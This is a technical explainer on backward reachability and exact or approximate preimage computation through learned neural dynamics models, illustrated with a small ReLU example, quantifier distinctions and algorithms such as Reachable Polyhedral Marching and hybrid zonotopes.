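# Backward reachability and preimage computation through neural dynamics models

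## Learned dynamics models and the question asked backward

Backward reachability analysis finds the states of a system that lead into a given set of states, usually a set that the system must avoid. For example, it can find the positions and speeds from which a robot hits an obstacle. Control engineers have long done this for systems whose equations they can write down. Where the equations are missing or awkward, they can train a neural network on examples of the system's motion and use the network instead. The backward problem is then to find the preimage of a given set of outputs, which is the set of all inputs that the network maps into it. The tools for computing the preimage, or a larger set that provably contains it, come mostly from the formal verification of neural networks, which proves statements about a network over whole regions of inputs instead of testing it point by point.

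### The model

A learned dynamics model is a neural network f that takes a system's current state x, a short list of numbers, and predicts the state one time step later, x' = f(x). Vincent and Schwager (2020), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, trained such a model for a damped pendulum. The state is the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, the time step is 0.1 seconds, and f has a single hidden layer of 12 neurons.

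If the system is controlled, the model also takes an action u: x' = f(x, u). In *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, an extended version of the work, Vincent and Schwager (2022) gave the pendulum a motor with a torque u between −5 and 5 newton-metres. A policy is a rule π that determines the action from the state, u = π(x). Substituting it into the model leaves a function of the state alone, g(x) = f(x, π(x)), which is how Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) set up their control problems in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. So a method for x' = f(x) also handles x' = f(x, u) once the policy is fixed. Without a fixed policy, or when a disturbance such as wind also acts on the system, "the states that lead to the unsafe region" has more than one meaning.

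If the policy is a network, g is a larger network. Vincent and Schwager built one for an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. One network predicts the camera's observation from the plane's position and heading, another turns the observation into a rudder angle, and a third predicts the next position and heading. Chained together, the three form a single network that maps the current state to the next.

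Most of the networks in this literature are ReLU networks, which compute layer by layer. Start with z₀ = x. Each hidden layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and replaces every negative entry of the result with zero:

zₖ = relu(Wₖ zₖ₋₁ + bₖ), with relu(t) = max(0, t) applied to each entry separately.

The last layer leaves out the relu, so f(x) = Wₙ zₙ₋₁ + bₙ. A neuron's pre-activation value is the input to its relu. As long as none of these values changes sign, every relu either passes its input on unchanged or returns zero, and the network is a single affine map x ↦ Cx + d. A ReLU network is therefore a continuous function made of affine pieces, each valid on its own polyhedron, a region cut out by linear inequalities. The motor-driven pendulum model had 217 pieces over the range that Vincent and Schwager examined, and the taxiing loop had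 93,298.

A network small enough to work by hand has one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x) − 1.5 = |x| − 1.5.

The network's first-layer weights are 1 and −1 with no biases, and its second layer adds the two hidden values and subtracts 1.5. At x = 2 the pre-activation values are 2 and −2, the relu leaves 2 and 0, and the output is 0.5. At x = −2 the pre-activation values are −2 and 2, and the output is again 0.5. The function does not model a physical system, but its sets are easy to check by hand. Different states can share a successor, which complicates going backward through larger networks too.

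### The operating domain and the unsafe region

The operating domain D is the bounded set of states over which the analysis runs. A backward analysis needs this limit more than a forward one, which already starts from a bounded set of initial states, because an unsafe region does not bound the states that can lead to it. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, give the example of velocity. A very fast vehicle could reach an obstacle in one step from far away, so the set of dangerous positions grows with the speeds the analysis allows, even if the vehicle would never start at those speeds. Likewise, a single ReLU returns zero for every x ≤ 0, so the preimage of zero is an infinite half-line. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, therefore restrict the definition of a preimage to a bounded box of inputs.

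For the small example, take D = [−3, 3]. There |x| lies between 0 and 3, so f(x) lies between −1.5 and 1.5, and f maps D into itself. Trajectories that start in D therefore never leave it, and an analysis confined to D covers them at every later step. A trained model need not map its domain into itself. Vincent and Schwager checked their damped pendulum by computation and found that every state with an angle within 90° and an angular velocity within 90° per second is back inside that box after 50 steps. Their result does not rule out trajectories that leave the box in between. If trajectories do leave D, the analyst must either enlarge D or treat leaving it as a separate outcome.

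The unsafe region U is the set of predicted states y = f(x) that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, Hy + d ≤ 0, the form used in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023). One of that paper's test systems is a point that moves along a line, with position and velocity as its state. Its obstacle is the box of positions from 4.5 to 5.0 and velocities from −0.25 to 0.25, which is described by four inequalities. An unsafe region with a more complicated shape can be handled the same way, by covering it with several such polyhedra, because the preimage of a union is the union of the preimages. In the small example, U = [1.25, 1.5], described by 1.25 − y ≤ 0 and y − 1.5 ≤ 0, and the system starts somewhere in the initial set I = [−1, 1].

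### Two directions

The forward question is where the states in I can go. After one step they occupy the image f(I), the set of all f(x) with x in I. In the example, |x| ranges from 0 to 1 over I, so f(I) = [−1.5, −0.5]. This interval does not intersect U, so the system is safe for one step.

The backward question is which states end in U. The answer is the preimage f⁻¹(U), the set of all x in D with f(x) in U. The condition 1.25 ≤ |x| − 1.5 ≤ 1.5 is the same as 2.75 ≤ |x| ≤ 3, so

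f⁻¹(U) = [−3, −2.75] ∪ [2.75, 3].

The preimage consists of two pieces, one at each end of the domain, with a combined length of 0.5 in a domain of length 6. Neither piece intersects I, so the backward check also shows that the system is safe for one step. With exact sets, the forward and backward checks must agree, because f(I) intersects U exactly when some x in I has f(x) in U, which is also exactly when I intersects f⁻¹(U). The preimage does not depend on I, so it can be reused for any initial set, while the image does not depend on U and can be reused for any unsafe region.

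For systems without neural networks, switching from forward to backward reachability is relatively simple. According to Rober and colleagues, it is harder with networks because many activation functions are not one-to-one and the weight matrices may have no inverse, so the layers cannot be run in reverse to recover the inputs. Backward methods therefore search the input space for states whose successors land in U, and for all but small networks they usually only approximate the set of such states.

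Forward and backward analysis can disagree when the sets are approximated. Rober and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that passes above or below an obstacle depending on where in the initial set it starts. If a forward method describes all future states with one convex set (a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points), that set must span both routes. It therefore covers the obstacle between them, and the method cannot certify the system even though it is safe. Working backward from the obstacle gives a set that does not overlap the initial states. The same argument appeared earlier in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022).

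The argument is sound for that picture, but it depends on the shapes of the sets, and the reverse holds for |x| − 1.5. The image of I is a single interval, while the preimage of U has two pieces. The smallest interval containing both pieces is the whole domain, [−3, 3], which includes I. A backward method that kept only one convex set would therefore flag I as possibly reaching U, while a forward method that kept one interval would show that it does not.

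Vincent and Schwager give a condition under which preimages cannot break up like this. If the network is a homeomorphism (continuous and one to one, with a continuous inverse), the preimage of a connected set is connected. The example is not a homeomorphism, since it maps both 2 and −2 to 0.5. They tested several of their trained models and were surprised to find that many were homeomorphisms, including the taxiing loop and a learned model of the van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-dimensional test system. A handful of small models from one group is weak evidence about learned dynamics in general. A connected set can also be badly curved, so assuming that the preimage is a single, simply shaped region is risky even when the network is a homeomorphism.

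### Sound answers

A verification method is sound if the property holds whenever the method reports that it does. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) also defines a complete method as one that never returns "unknown" and reports a violation only when one exists. Sound but incomplete methods are the common compromise because they scale better.

A sound approximation of the preimage can be outer or inner. An outer approximation, or over-approximation, is a computed set that provably contains the whole preimage. If I does not intersect it, no state in I goes to U. An inner approximation, or under-approximation, is a computed set that provably lies inside the preimage. If I intersects it, some state in I goes to U. When I intersects the outer set but not the inner one, neither conclusion follows, and the analyst has to tighten one of the approximations. In the example, [−3, −2.5]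 ∪ [2.5, 3] is an outer approximation and [2.8, 2.9] is an inner one. Rober and colleagues use outer approximations for obstacles and recommend inner ones for goals, where every state in the set should be certain to arrive.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since the whole domain D is a sound outer approximation of any preimage and the empty set is a sound inner one. A useful outer approximation must also be tight, which Kotha and colleagues measure by dividing its volume by the volume of the true preimage. In the example, the outer set above scores 1/0.5 = 2, and D scores 6/0.5 = 12. Sampling cannot replace either kind of set. If a million random states all avoid U, that is some evidence of safety, but dangerous states may lie between the samples. Kotha and colleagues do estimate their volumes from a million samples, so their tightness scores are estimates even though the enclosures are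 guaranteed. These guarantees apply only to f, whose predictions may differ from what the real system does.

A finite abstraction extends the same idea to many steps. It divides D into finitely many cells, which become the nodes of a graph, and adds an edge from one cell to another whenever some state in the first can move to some state in the second. The abstraction is sound if every possible transition has an edge. Extra edges don't affect soundness, though they may produce false alarms. If the graph has no path from the initial cells to the unsafe ones, which an ordinary graph search can check, the model has no such trajectory. For example, with D cut into six cells of length 1, the cell [2, 3] has the image [0.5, 1.5], so it needs edges to [0, 1] and [1, 2]. Without the edge to [1, 2], the graph would miss every route into U from that side.

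Methods for building finite abstractions differ in how they draw edges. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) enlarges each target cell by an error margin and draws an edge if the image of the source cell touches the enlarged cell. Other methods start from observed behaviour of the system. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes some that give only probabilistic guarantees, so the abstraction may be wrong on a small part of the state space, which more computation can shrink. A learned dynamics model avoids this particular weakness because its weights are known and a verifier can bound its output for every state in a cell.

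### Methods built for a neighbouring problem

Most published methods for going backward were designed for neural feedback loops, which are systems with known dynamics and a neural network controller, rather than for learned dynamics models. The next state is x' = p(x, π(x)), where p is a formula the engineer writes down, often Ax + Bu + c, and only π is trained. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) computes inner approximations of the preimage under the closed loop, which these papers call a backprojection set, and Rober and colleagues compute outer ones. Among the earlier methods they survey, Rober and colleagues single out Vincent and Schwager's as one for a network that models the dynamics, and note that it works only for ReLU activations.

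The methods carry over because many of them need only a network, a bounded set of inputs, and linear inequalities on the output. Kotha and colleagues take the feedback loop x' = Ax + Bπ(x) and rewrite the entire step, dynamics included, as one feedforward ReLU network. To do this, they must pass the term Ax through the ReLU layers of π unchanged. They find a lower bound M on each value v that must pass through. Since v − M is never negative, relu(v − M) + M = v. For the moving point, the result is a network with layers of 12, 7 and 2 neurons. The algorithm does not distinguish weights that came from physics from weights that came from training, so it can also be applied to a network whose weights all came from training.

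The same rewriting handles a common design in which the network predicts only the change of state, x' = x + Δt · N(x), where N is the trained network and Δt is the time step. Li and colleagues don't need the rewriting because their verifier accepts any computation graph, meaning any function expressed as a chain of elementary operations. One of their introductory examples is a residual model of this kind.

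Some of these techniques don't carry over to learned dynamics models. Rober and colleagues begin each backward step by ignoring the controller and asking which states could reach the target under any permitted action. When the dynamics are linear, they can answer this with a quick linear program. This shrinks the region where they must then approximate the network. A learned model x' = f(x) has no such linear form and no separate action to vary, so the approximation must initially cover all of D. Kotha and colleagues observe that bounds derived from such a wide input region are almost vacuous, so their method also uses the inequalities that define U.

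The networks in their experiments are also small. The largest control network, for a quadrotor with six state variables, has layers of 26, 26, 9, 9 and 3 neurons, and the learned pendulum and oscillator models mentioned above are of similar size or smaller. It follows from the mathematics that the methods apply to learned dynamics models, but the experiments do not test how well they perform on large ones.

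## Which states count as able to reach the unsafe region

When a model takes an action or a disturbance as input, a single state can have many successors, some of which may be in U while others are not. Whether such a state belongs in the backward set depends on whether a policy fixes the input, a controller is free to choose it, or nobody controls it. A precise definition therefore attaches a quantifier, "for some" or "for every", to each input. A set computed with the wrong quantifier can appear to prove something false.

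### Five conditions on one model

Add an action u to the small network from before:

f(x, u) = |x| − 1.5 + u, with u in V = [−0.1, 0.1].

This is still a ReLU network, because u = relu(u) − relu(−u). The next state is f(x, u) + e, where e is a disturbance in E = [−0.05, 0.05]. The policy is π(x) = 0, which gives back the earlier model. The domain is still D = [−3, 3] and the unsafe region is still U = [1.25, 1.5].

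Each row of the table defines a one-step backward set as all x in D that meet the row's condition. The disturbance is zero in the first three rows.

| Input | Condition on x | Positive half of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | f(x, π(x)) ∈ U | [2.75, 3] |
| Some action | f(x, u) ∈ U for some u in V | [2.65, 3] |
| Every action | f(x, u) ∈ U for every u in V | [2.85, 2.9] |
| Some disturbance, fixed policy | f(x, π(x)) + e ∈ U for some e in E | [2.7, 3] |
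| Every disturbance, fixed policy | f(x, π(x)) + e ∈ U for every e in E | [2.8, 2.95] |

The model treats x and −x alike, so each interval has a mirror image on the negative side.

At x = 2.7 the policy leads to 1.2, just short of U, but the action 0.1 leads to 1.3, inside U. At x = 2.87 the allowed actions lead to values between 1.27 and 1.47, so no action avoids U. At x = 2.95 the policy leads to 1.45, inside U, while the action 0.1 overshoots U and leads to 1.55.

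### Backreachable and backprojection sets

Rober and colleagues name two of these sets. The backreachable set (the "some action" row) contains the states from which some admissible control leads to the target in one step. The backprojection set (the "fixed policy" row) contains the states from which the network's own control leads to the target in one step.

The backreachable set depends on the limits of the action but not on the policy, so it contains the backprojection set of every policy that respects those limits. This is useful to an engineer who expects to retrain the policy, because if the initial states lie outside the backreachable set, no policy within those limits can take the model from them to U in one step. The drawback is that the set can include false alarms, such as 2.7, from which the current policy misses U.

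The names for these sets are not standard. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) uses "backward reachable set" for the states that reach the target under the network's own policy. It describes the set of Rober and colleagues as the states that reach the target "under any admissible control". Here "any" could mean "some" or "every", but the formula of Rober and colleagues uses "there exists". Wetzlinger and Althoff (2025) found so many conflicting definitions that they put the quantifiers into the names of their own sets in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*.

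If a learned dynamics model takes the action as an input, the analyst finds the backreachable set by computing the preimage of U over pairs (x, u) and then projecting it onto x. In the example, the positive half of the preimage is the strip of pairs with 2.75 ≤ x + u ≤ 3, and its projection, cut off at the edge of D, is [2.65, 3].

The "every action" set takes one more operation. The analyst finds the state-action pairs that miss U, projects them onto x, and removes the result from D, which leaves the states from which every action reaches U. The complement of a polyhedron is a union of half-spaces, one for each inequality that a point can violate, so a preimage method that handles polyhedra also handles this case. Removal reverses the direction of the approximation, so an outer approximation of the states that can avoid U gives an inner approximation of the states that cannot.

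### May and must

Akinwande and colleagues fix the policy and let a bounded perturbation act at every step. For each state x they define next(x), the set of all its possible successors, and from it two backward sets:

- x *may* reach U if next(x) ∩ U ≠ ∅, so at least one successor lies in U;
- x *must* reach U if next(x) ⊆ U, so all of them do.

For t steps, the definitions use the set of states reachable from x in exactly t steps instead of next(x). In the example, the may set is the "some disturbance" row and the must set is the "every disturbance" row. The successors of x = 2.72 fill [1.17, 1.27], which overlaps the lower end of U, so 2.72 is in the may set but not the must set. The successors of x = 2.9 fill [1.35, 1.45], which lies entirely inside U, so 2.9 is in both sets.

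The same distinction arises without any disturbance when a verifier replaces the network with bounds. The true model has one successor for each state, but the bounds allow a range of them. Rober and colleagues define their outer approximation as the states for which some successor allowed by the bounds lies in the target, and their inner approximation as the states for which all of them do. Suppose a verifier has shown only that the output lies within 0.05 of |x| − 1.5. The same arithmetic as for the disturbance gives an outer approximation of [2.7, 3] and an inner one of [2.8, 2.95]. The true preimage, [2.75, 3], lies between them.

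### Which approximation a proof needs

Proofs still use outer approximations for obstacles and inner approximations for goals, but they must also start from the right set. Akinwande and colleagues use the may set to prove that the system avoids U and the must set to prove that it will reach a goal.

Suppose the system starts somewhere in [2.71, 2.74] and the disturbance is active. The system is unsafe, because a disturbance of 0.05 takes it from 2.74 to 1.29, inside U. The must set is [2.8, 2.95], and [2.78, 2.97] is a sound outer approximation of it. The initial states lie outside this approximation, but that shows only that the system is not certain to enter U, and safety requires that it cannot. An inner approximation of the may set can also miss unsafe initial states. For example, [2.8, 2.9] lies inside the may set but contains none of the initial states.

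Now let [1.25, 1.5] be a charging dock that a robot should reach. The initial states [2.71, 2.74] all lie in the may set, so the robot can reach the dock from each of them. But with no disturbance, even 2.74 leads only to 1.24, just short of the dock. Arrival is guaranteed only from states in the must set, and showing that a state lies in a known subset of that set is enough to prove it. Such subsets, called inner approximations, are usually harder to compute than outer approximations, according to *Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control* (2026).

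A state outside the "every action" set has at least one action that avoids U, but a given policy may not take it. From the state 2.8, the action −0.1 leads to 1.2, outside U, whereas the policy in the example takes a different action and moves the system to 1.3, inside U. Certifying a particular policy therefore requires the backprojection set or a set that contains it.

### When an action and a disturbance compete

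Many problems have both a controller that tries to avoid U and a disturbance that may push the system in. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, use two aircraft as an example. The target set contains the states in which the aircraft are within the five-mile horizontal separation that the US aviation regulator requires. One aircraft steers to keep its distance, and the analysis treats the other's motion as a disturbance. The dangerous states are those from which the disturbance can bring about a loss of separation despite the best control. For one step of a learned model, the condition is:

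for every u in V there is some e in E with f(x, u) + e ∈ U.

A state counts as able to reach a goal if some u gets it there for every e. Wetzlinger and Althoff call the set of these states EA, short for "exists, for all". They call the set for an unsafe region AE, short for "for all, exists", because it contains the states where, for every u, some e leads into the region. They compute an outer approximation of the AE set and an inner approximation of the EA set.

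The order of the quantifiers over actions and disturbances matters. If the action range in the example is widened to [−0.15, 0.15], the actions alone spread the successors over an interval of length 0.3. U has length 0.25, so no single disturbance can put the system in U for every action. But if the disturbance may depend on the action, then from any state between 2.85 and 2.9, every action can be met with a disturbance that puts the system in U. From 2.87, the action 0.15 overshoots U to 1.52, and a disturbance of −0.05 brings the state back to 1.47. The action −0.15 falls short at 1.22, and a disturbance of 0.05 raises the state to 1.27.

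Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, an established method that solves a partial differential equation over a grid of states, lets the disturbance depend on the present and past values of the control but not on future ones. Bansal and colleagues explain that a safety proof has to cover whichever possible disturbance happens to be worst for the chosen control, even though a disturbance such as wind does not react to the pilot. This convention is still standard. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) uses it and describes the resulting notion of safety as conservative.

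### At one time or at any time

A backward reachable set contains the states from which the model can be in the unsafe region U after exactly k steps. A backward reachable tube contains the states from which it can enter U at some step up to a horizon K. Checking safety requires the tube, because a system that enters U at step 3 and has left it by step 5 has still failed.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which the dynamics model and the controller are both small trained networks with internal memory. The result is a set of initial states that reach an unsafe box in exactly 5 steps of 0.1 seconds each. To rule out any entry within the half second, an analyst would also need the sets for steps 1 to 4. Even then, the union of these sets, called the backward reachable tube, covers only the sampled instants,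 because a discrete-time model has no states between them.

With a fixed policy and no disturbance, the tube is the union of the sets for the individual steps. In the small model, no state in D has a successor beyond 1.5, and the one-step preimage begins at 2.75, so the two-step set is empty. The tube for any horizon is therefore U together with its one-step preimage.

The union of the backward reachable sets can be smaller than the backward reachable tube when states must reach the target for every value of an input. Mitchell (2007), in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, gives the example of a point that moves left along a line at a speed between 1 and 3, with the target [−1, 0]. A point that starts at x can be anywhere in [x − 3t, x − t] at time t. This interval has length 2t, so after t = 1/2 it no longer fits inside the target, and no state is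 certain to be in the target at time t. But every point that starts at x > 0 enters the target by time x, even at the slowest speed. The tube is therefore [−1, t], which keeps growing with t, while the union of the sets stops growing at [−1, 1/2].

If the system starts in [1, 2], every input drives it into the target. Checking the backward reachable set for each time separately finds no overlap with [1, 2], which wrongly suggests that some input avoids the target. Each set includes only states from which all inputs put the system in the target at the same time. The tube also includes states from which the time of entry depends on the input.

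The tube for an unlimited horizon also determines the largest set within the constraints that a controller can hold the system in indefinitely. This set is what remains after removing the states from which failure is unavoidable under the worst disturbance. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) restates this known result.

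### Mitchell's eight constructs

Mitchell distinguishes eight reachability constructs by whether the analysis runs forward or backward, whether it yields a set or a tube, and whether the input is chosen to make the result as large or as small as possible. Maximal constructs contain the states that trajectories can reach, or from which they can reach the target, under at least one input, while minimal constructs contain only the states for which this holds under every input.

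| Construct | Maximal version: can it prove that every input is safe? | Minimal version: can it prove that a safe input exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward set | Yes, if checked at every time | No |
| Forward tube | Yes | No |
| Backward set | Yes, if checked at every time | No |
| Backward tube | Yes | Yes |

The maximal column covers worst-case inputs. The system is unsafe if some input takes some initial state to some unsafe state at some time. The quantifiers are all "some", so their order does not matter. Tracing trajectories forward from the initial states or backward from the unsafe states therefore gives the same verdict.

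The minimal column covers best-case inputs, where a controller avoids U if it can. The system is unsafe if there is an initial state from which every input leads into U at some time. The initial state must now be chosen first, then the input, and last the time and place of entry. The minimal backward tube follows this order. The minimal backward set fixes the time too early, before the input, as in the example of the point on the line. The minimal forward constructs fix the place of entry before the input and the initial state after it.

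Mitchell shows the consequences with a point that moves right at speed 1 while a controller sets its vertical speed between −1 and 1. The point starts at a horizontal position between 0 and 2 and a height between −2 and 2. An obstacle occupies horizontal positions 5 to 7 and heights −4 to 4. From position 2 and height 0, the point reaches position 5 after 3 time units at a height between −3 and 3, so it hits the obstacle whatever the controller does. The minimal forward tube ends at position 4 and never touches the obstacle, because it contains only points that the system can reach from somewhere in the initial set under every input, and different inputs lead to the obstacle at different heights. A safety check using this tube would wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

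If the two height ranges are exchanged, so that the point starts between −4 and 4 and the obstacle spans −2 to 2, the controller can always steer clear. The minimal forward tube extends to position 6 and overlaps the obstacle, giving a false alarm. Every input takes some start to the middle of the obstacle's front face, but that start differs between inputs, and each start has an input that avoids the obstacle. The minimal backward tube gives the right answer in both cases. The forward tube is useful for a different purpose. Choi and colleagues show that a variant of it, if its boundary is smooth, is a set in which a controller can hold the system despite disturbances.

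Mitchell notes that the classification also applies to discrete systems, so it covers learned dynamics models. He treats numerical error separately, and backward analysis tends to do worse on it. He also proves that forward and backward algorithms are interchangeable when the dynamics can run in reverse, because a backward tube is then the forward tube of the reversed system. Learned models that are not one to one, like the small network, cannot be reversed, so their preimages have to be computed from f itself.

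## Computing the exact preimage of a ReLU network

For a learned dynamics model, the backward sets defined so far all reduce to preimages of polyhedra, sometimes followed by a projection or a removal. A ReLU network consists of finitely many affine pieces, so an algorithm can compute these preimages exactly, as finite unions of polyhedra. Inside a bounded domain D, these polyhedra are polytopes (bounded polyhedra).

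### Pulling a polyhedron back through the layers

The most direct method starts at the unsafe region and works from the last layer to the first. Each hidden layer applies an affine map and then a ReLU, so the method needs a rule for computing the preimage under each.

For the affine map, suppose the target is the polyhedron Hy + d ≤ 0 and the layer computes y = Wx + b. Substituting for y gives the preimage:

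HWx + (Hb + d) ≤ 0.

This list has as many inequalities as the original, now in terms of x. The rule uses matrix products and never inverts W, so it works even if W is singular or not square. If W maps some nonzero vector to zero, any nonempty preimage is unbounded. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (Forets and Schilling, 2023) gives the example of the map −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ + 2 with the target interval [2, 3], whose preimage is the infinite band 0 ≤ −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ ≤ 1. If the new inequalities contradict each other, the preimage is empty, which a linear program can detect.

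For the relu, fix which of the layer's n neurons are on (pre-activation value at least zero) and which are off (at most zero). Under a fixed pattern, the relu multiplies the vector v of pre-activation values by a diagonal matrix S, which has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The part of the preimage with this pattern is therefore the polyhedron

HSv + d ≤ 0, with vᵢ ≥ 0 for each neuron that is on and vᵢ ≤ 0 for each that is off.

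The whole preimage is the union of these polyhedra over all 2ⁿ patterns. Forets and Schilling pull their band back through a relu with two neurons:

- With both neurons on, the result is the part of the band in the positive quadrant.
- With only the second on, it is the half-infinite strip v₁ ≤ 0, 0 ≤ v₂ ≤ 3.125.
- With only the first on, −0.46v₁ would have to be at least zero, so this pattern adds nothing.
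- With both off, it is the whole negative quadrant, because the relu outputs (0, 0), which lies in the band.

One polyhedron has become three, and the next layer back has to process each of them.

Computing the exact preimage of the unsafe region U = [1.25, 1.5] under the small network f(x) = |x| − 1.5 takes three steps. The network's output is z₁ + z₂ − 1.5, where z₁ = relu(x) and z₂ = relu(−x).

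1. Substituting the last layer turns U into the strip 2.75 ≤ z₁ + z₂ ≤ 3.
2. The relu layer has four patterns. With only the first neuron on, the strip becomes 2.75 ≤ v₁ ≤ 3 with v₂ ≤ 0. With only the second on, it becomes 2.75 ≤ v₂ ≤ 3 with v₁ ≤ 0. With both on, it stays 2.75 ≤ v₁ + v₂ ≤ 3 with both values at least zero. With both off, the sum is 0, which lies outside the strip, so this piece is empty.
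3. Substituting v₁ = x and v₂ = −x turns the first two pieces into [2.75, 3] and [−3, −2.75]. The piece with both neurons on requires x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0, so x = 0, but then the sum is 0 and the piece is empty.

The result is the preimage found earlier by hand. The piece with both neurons on was a nonempty polytope in the space of pre-activation values, but no input maps into it, and the algorithm detected this only after going back one more layer. Forets and Schilling observed the same effect in networks with many neurons per layer, where most of the sets were empty.

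The idea is older than ReLU networks. Forets and Schilling credit Maire, who proposed propagating polyhedra backward through a network in 1999. That line of work aimed to extract readable rules from trained networks. Most networks then used the smooth sigmoid, which Maire had to replace with a piecewise-affine approximation, so the preimage was approximate too. His algorithm and its successors also assumed a bounded input domain, bounded activation values, or an activation function that takes every output value. Forets and Schilling restated the method without these assumptions, which exclude the ReLU. They note that recent researchers in backward reachability seem unaware of the earlier work.

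In one of their experiments, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on 100 samples of x²/20 between −20 and 20. They then computed the preimage of [100, 105], which is far above any output in the training data. The true function reaches this range when x is between 44.72 and 45.83 or between −45.83 and −44.72. The network reaches it on [68.46, 71.48] and [−80.88, −77.35], so it has kept the parabola's two branches but misplaced them and lost the symmetry. A forward search would have required guessing which inputs to check. The same method also proved that the network's output is always positive, because the preimage of y ≤ 0 is empty.

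### Walking from one region to the next

The layer-by-layer method produces no part of the preimage until it reaches the input, and it spends time on activation patterns that no input produces. Vincent and Schwager's Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM) algorithm avoids both problems by working in the input space from the start. It finds, one at a time, the polyhedra on which the network is affine, moving from each to its neighbours.

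The walk begins at any point of D. Evaluating the network there shows which neurons are on. With that pattern fixed, every neuron's pre-activation value is an affine function of x, so each neuron stays on or off as long as x satisfies a single linear inequality. Together these inequalities define the region around the starting point. Most of them are redundant, meaning that removing them leaves the region unchanged. To test an inequality aᵀx ≤ b, RPM drops it and solves a linear program to maximize aᵀx under the others. The inequality is redundant if the maximum is at most b. A quick check with bounding boxes can remove up to 90% of the redundant inequalities before RPM solves any of these linear programs.

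Each remaining inequality describes a face of the region, and a neighbouring region lies on the other side of that face. To find the neighbour's activation pattern, RPM switches the neurons whose boundary is that face. Switching a neuron can change the inequalities of neurons in later layers, so the algorithm updates those too. It then repeats the procedure from each new neighbour until it has visited every region in D.

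In each region the network is a known affine map Cx + c, where c is a constant vector. The substitution rule gives the inputs that this map sends into U, and intersecting them with the region gives one exact piece of the preimage. A single pass over the regions can compute the preimages of several targets, which is useful for a finite abstraction with many target cells.

In the small network, RPM starts at x = 2, where the first neuron is on and the second is off. The region is x ≥ 0, the map is x − 1.5, and the piece of the preimage is [2.75, 3]. The region's only face inside D is x = 0, which is the boundary of both neurons, so both must switch. Switching only the first would turn both neurons off, a pattern that occurs only at x = 0. After both switch, the region is x ≤ 0, the map is −x − 1.5, and the piece is [−3, −2.75]. RPM visits two regions, while the layer-by-layer method considered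 four patterns.

Because RPM computes the preimage piece by piece, an analyst can stop as soon as it finds an unsafe state. Vincent and Schwager tested this on networks that issue collision warnings for unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. On two networks that violated a safety property, RPM found an unsafe input in 0.01 seconds, while the fastest exact layer-by-layer method took between 5 and 7 seconds. On two networks that satisfied the property, RPM had to finish the whole walk to prove it and took 20 and 32 seconds, about twice as long as the layer-by-layer method. At any moment, the pieces found so far form an inner approximation of the preimage, which can prove that a system is unsafe but not that it is safe.

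The walk is shorter if the network is a homeomorphism, because the preimage of a connected set is then connected. RPM can start from a region that contains part of the preimage and extend the walk only from regions that also do. Vincent and Schwager check for this property using a known theorem about piecewise-affine functions. For each region, they compute the determinant of the top-left r × r block of the affine map's matrix C, for every r up to the number of state variables. If, for each r, the determinants are nonzero and have the same sign in all regions, the function is a homeomorphism. The small network fails the test because its two slopes are 1 and −1.

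A learned model of the van der Pol oscillator has two hidden layers of 20 neurons and 248 regions. Chaining ten copies to predict ten steps ahead gives a network with 33,946 regions. A chain of homeomorphisms is itself a homeomorphism, so testing the 248 regions was enough to show that the ten-step network is one. RPM then explored only 2,735 of its regions, and the computation took 1 minute instead of 16.

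This gain may be harder to obtain for unsafe regions. The experiment's target was a small set around a stable resting point of the model. Because a resting point maps to itself, it lies in the target's preimage and gives the walk a place to start. For an arbitrary unsafe region, the analyst must first find a state that leads there. The theorem also concerns the preimage in the whole space. The boundary of D may cut a connected but curved preimage into separate parts, and a walk that never leaves D could miss some of them. For a safety proof, the walk must either follow the preimage outside D or visit every region inside D.

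### The pendulum that leaned to one side

Vincent and Schwager chained 50 copies of their 12-neuron damped pendulum model into a single network with 600 hidden neurons that predicts the state five seconds ahead. A network of that size could have up to 2⁶⁰⁰ on/off patterns, but RPM found 2,781 regions for states within 90° and 90° per second of rest. The forward analysis of all of them took 87 seconds on a laptop from 2013.

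The backward analysis computed the set of initial states that end within 5° of vertical and 2° per second of rest after exactly 50 steps. This set contained only states with positive angles. A real pendulum's dynamics and the target are both symmetric, so if one initial state reaches the target, the state with the opposite angle and velocity does too. The asymmetry therefore came from the trained network.

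Simulation could easily have missed this defect. The trajectory that Vincent and Schwager plot starts at 30° and settles toward the origin, as a damped pendulum should. The backward set revealed the defect, and they suggest using such findings to guide retraining. The result shows only that no trajectory starting from a negative angle is inside this small target at step 50, not that the model fails to settle from those angles. Some trajectories may be inside the target at another step or settle just outside it.

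### Hybrid zonotopes

A list of polytopes can become very long. A hybrid zonotope is a more compact exact description of the same kind of set. It consists of all points

G₁ξ + G₂β + c, where A₁ξ + A₂β = b,

in which ξ is a vector of continuous variables between −1 and 1, and β is a vector of binary variables that each equal −1 or 1. Every choice of the binary variables gives one convex piece, possibly empty, so k binary variables can describe up to 2ᵏ pieces. The preimage in the small example needs one variable of each kind and no equations:

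f⁻¹(U) = {2.875β + 0.125ξ}.

With β = 1 this is [2.75, 3], and with β = −1 it is [−3, −2.75].

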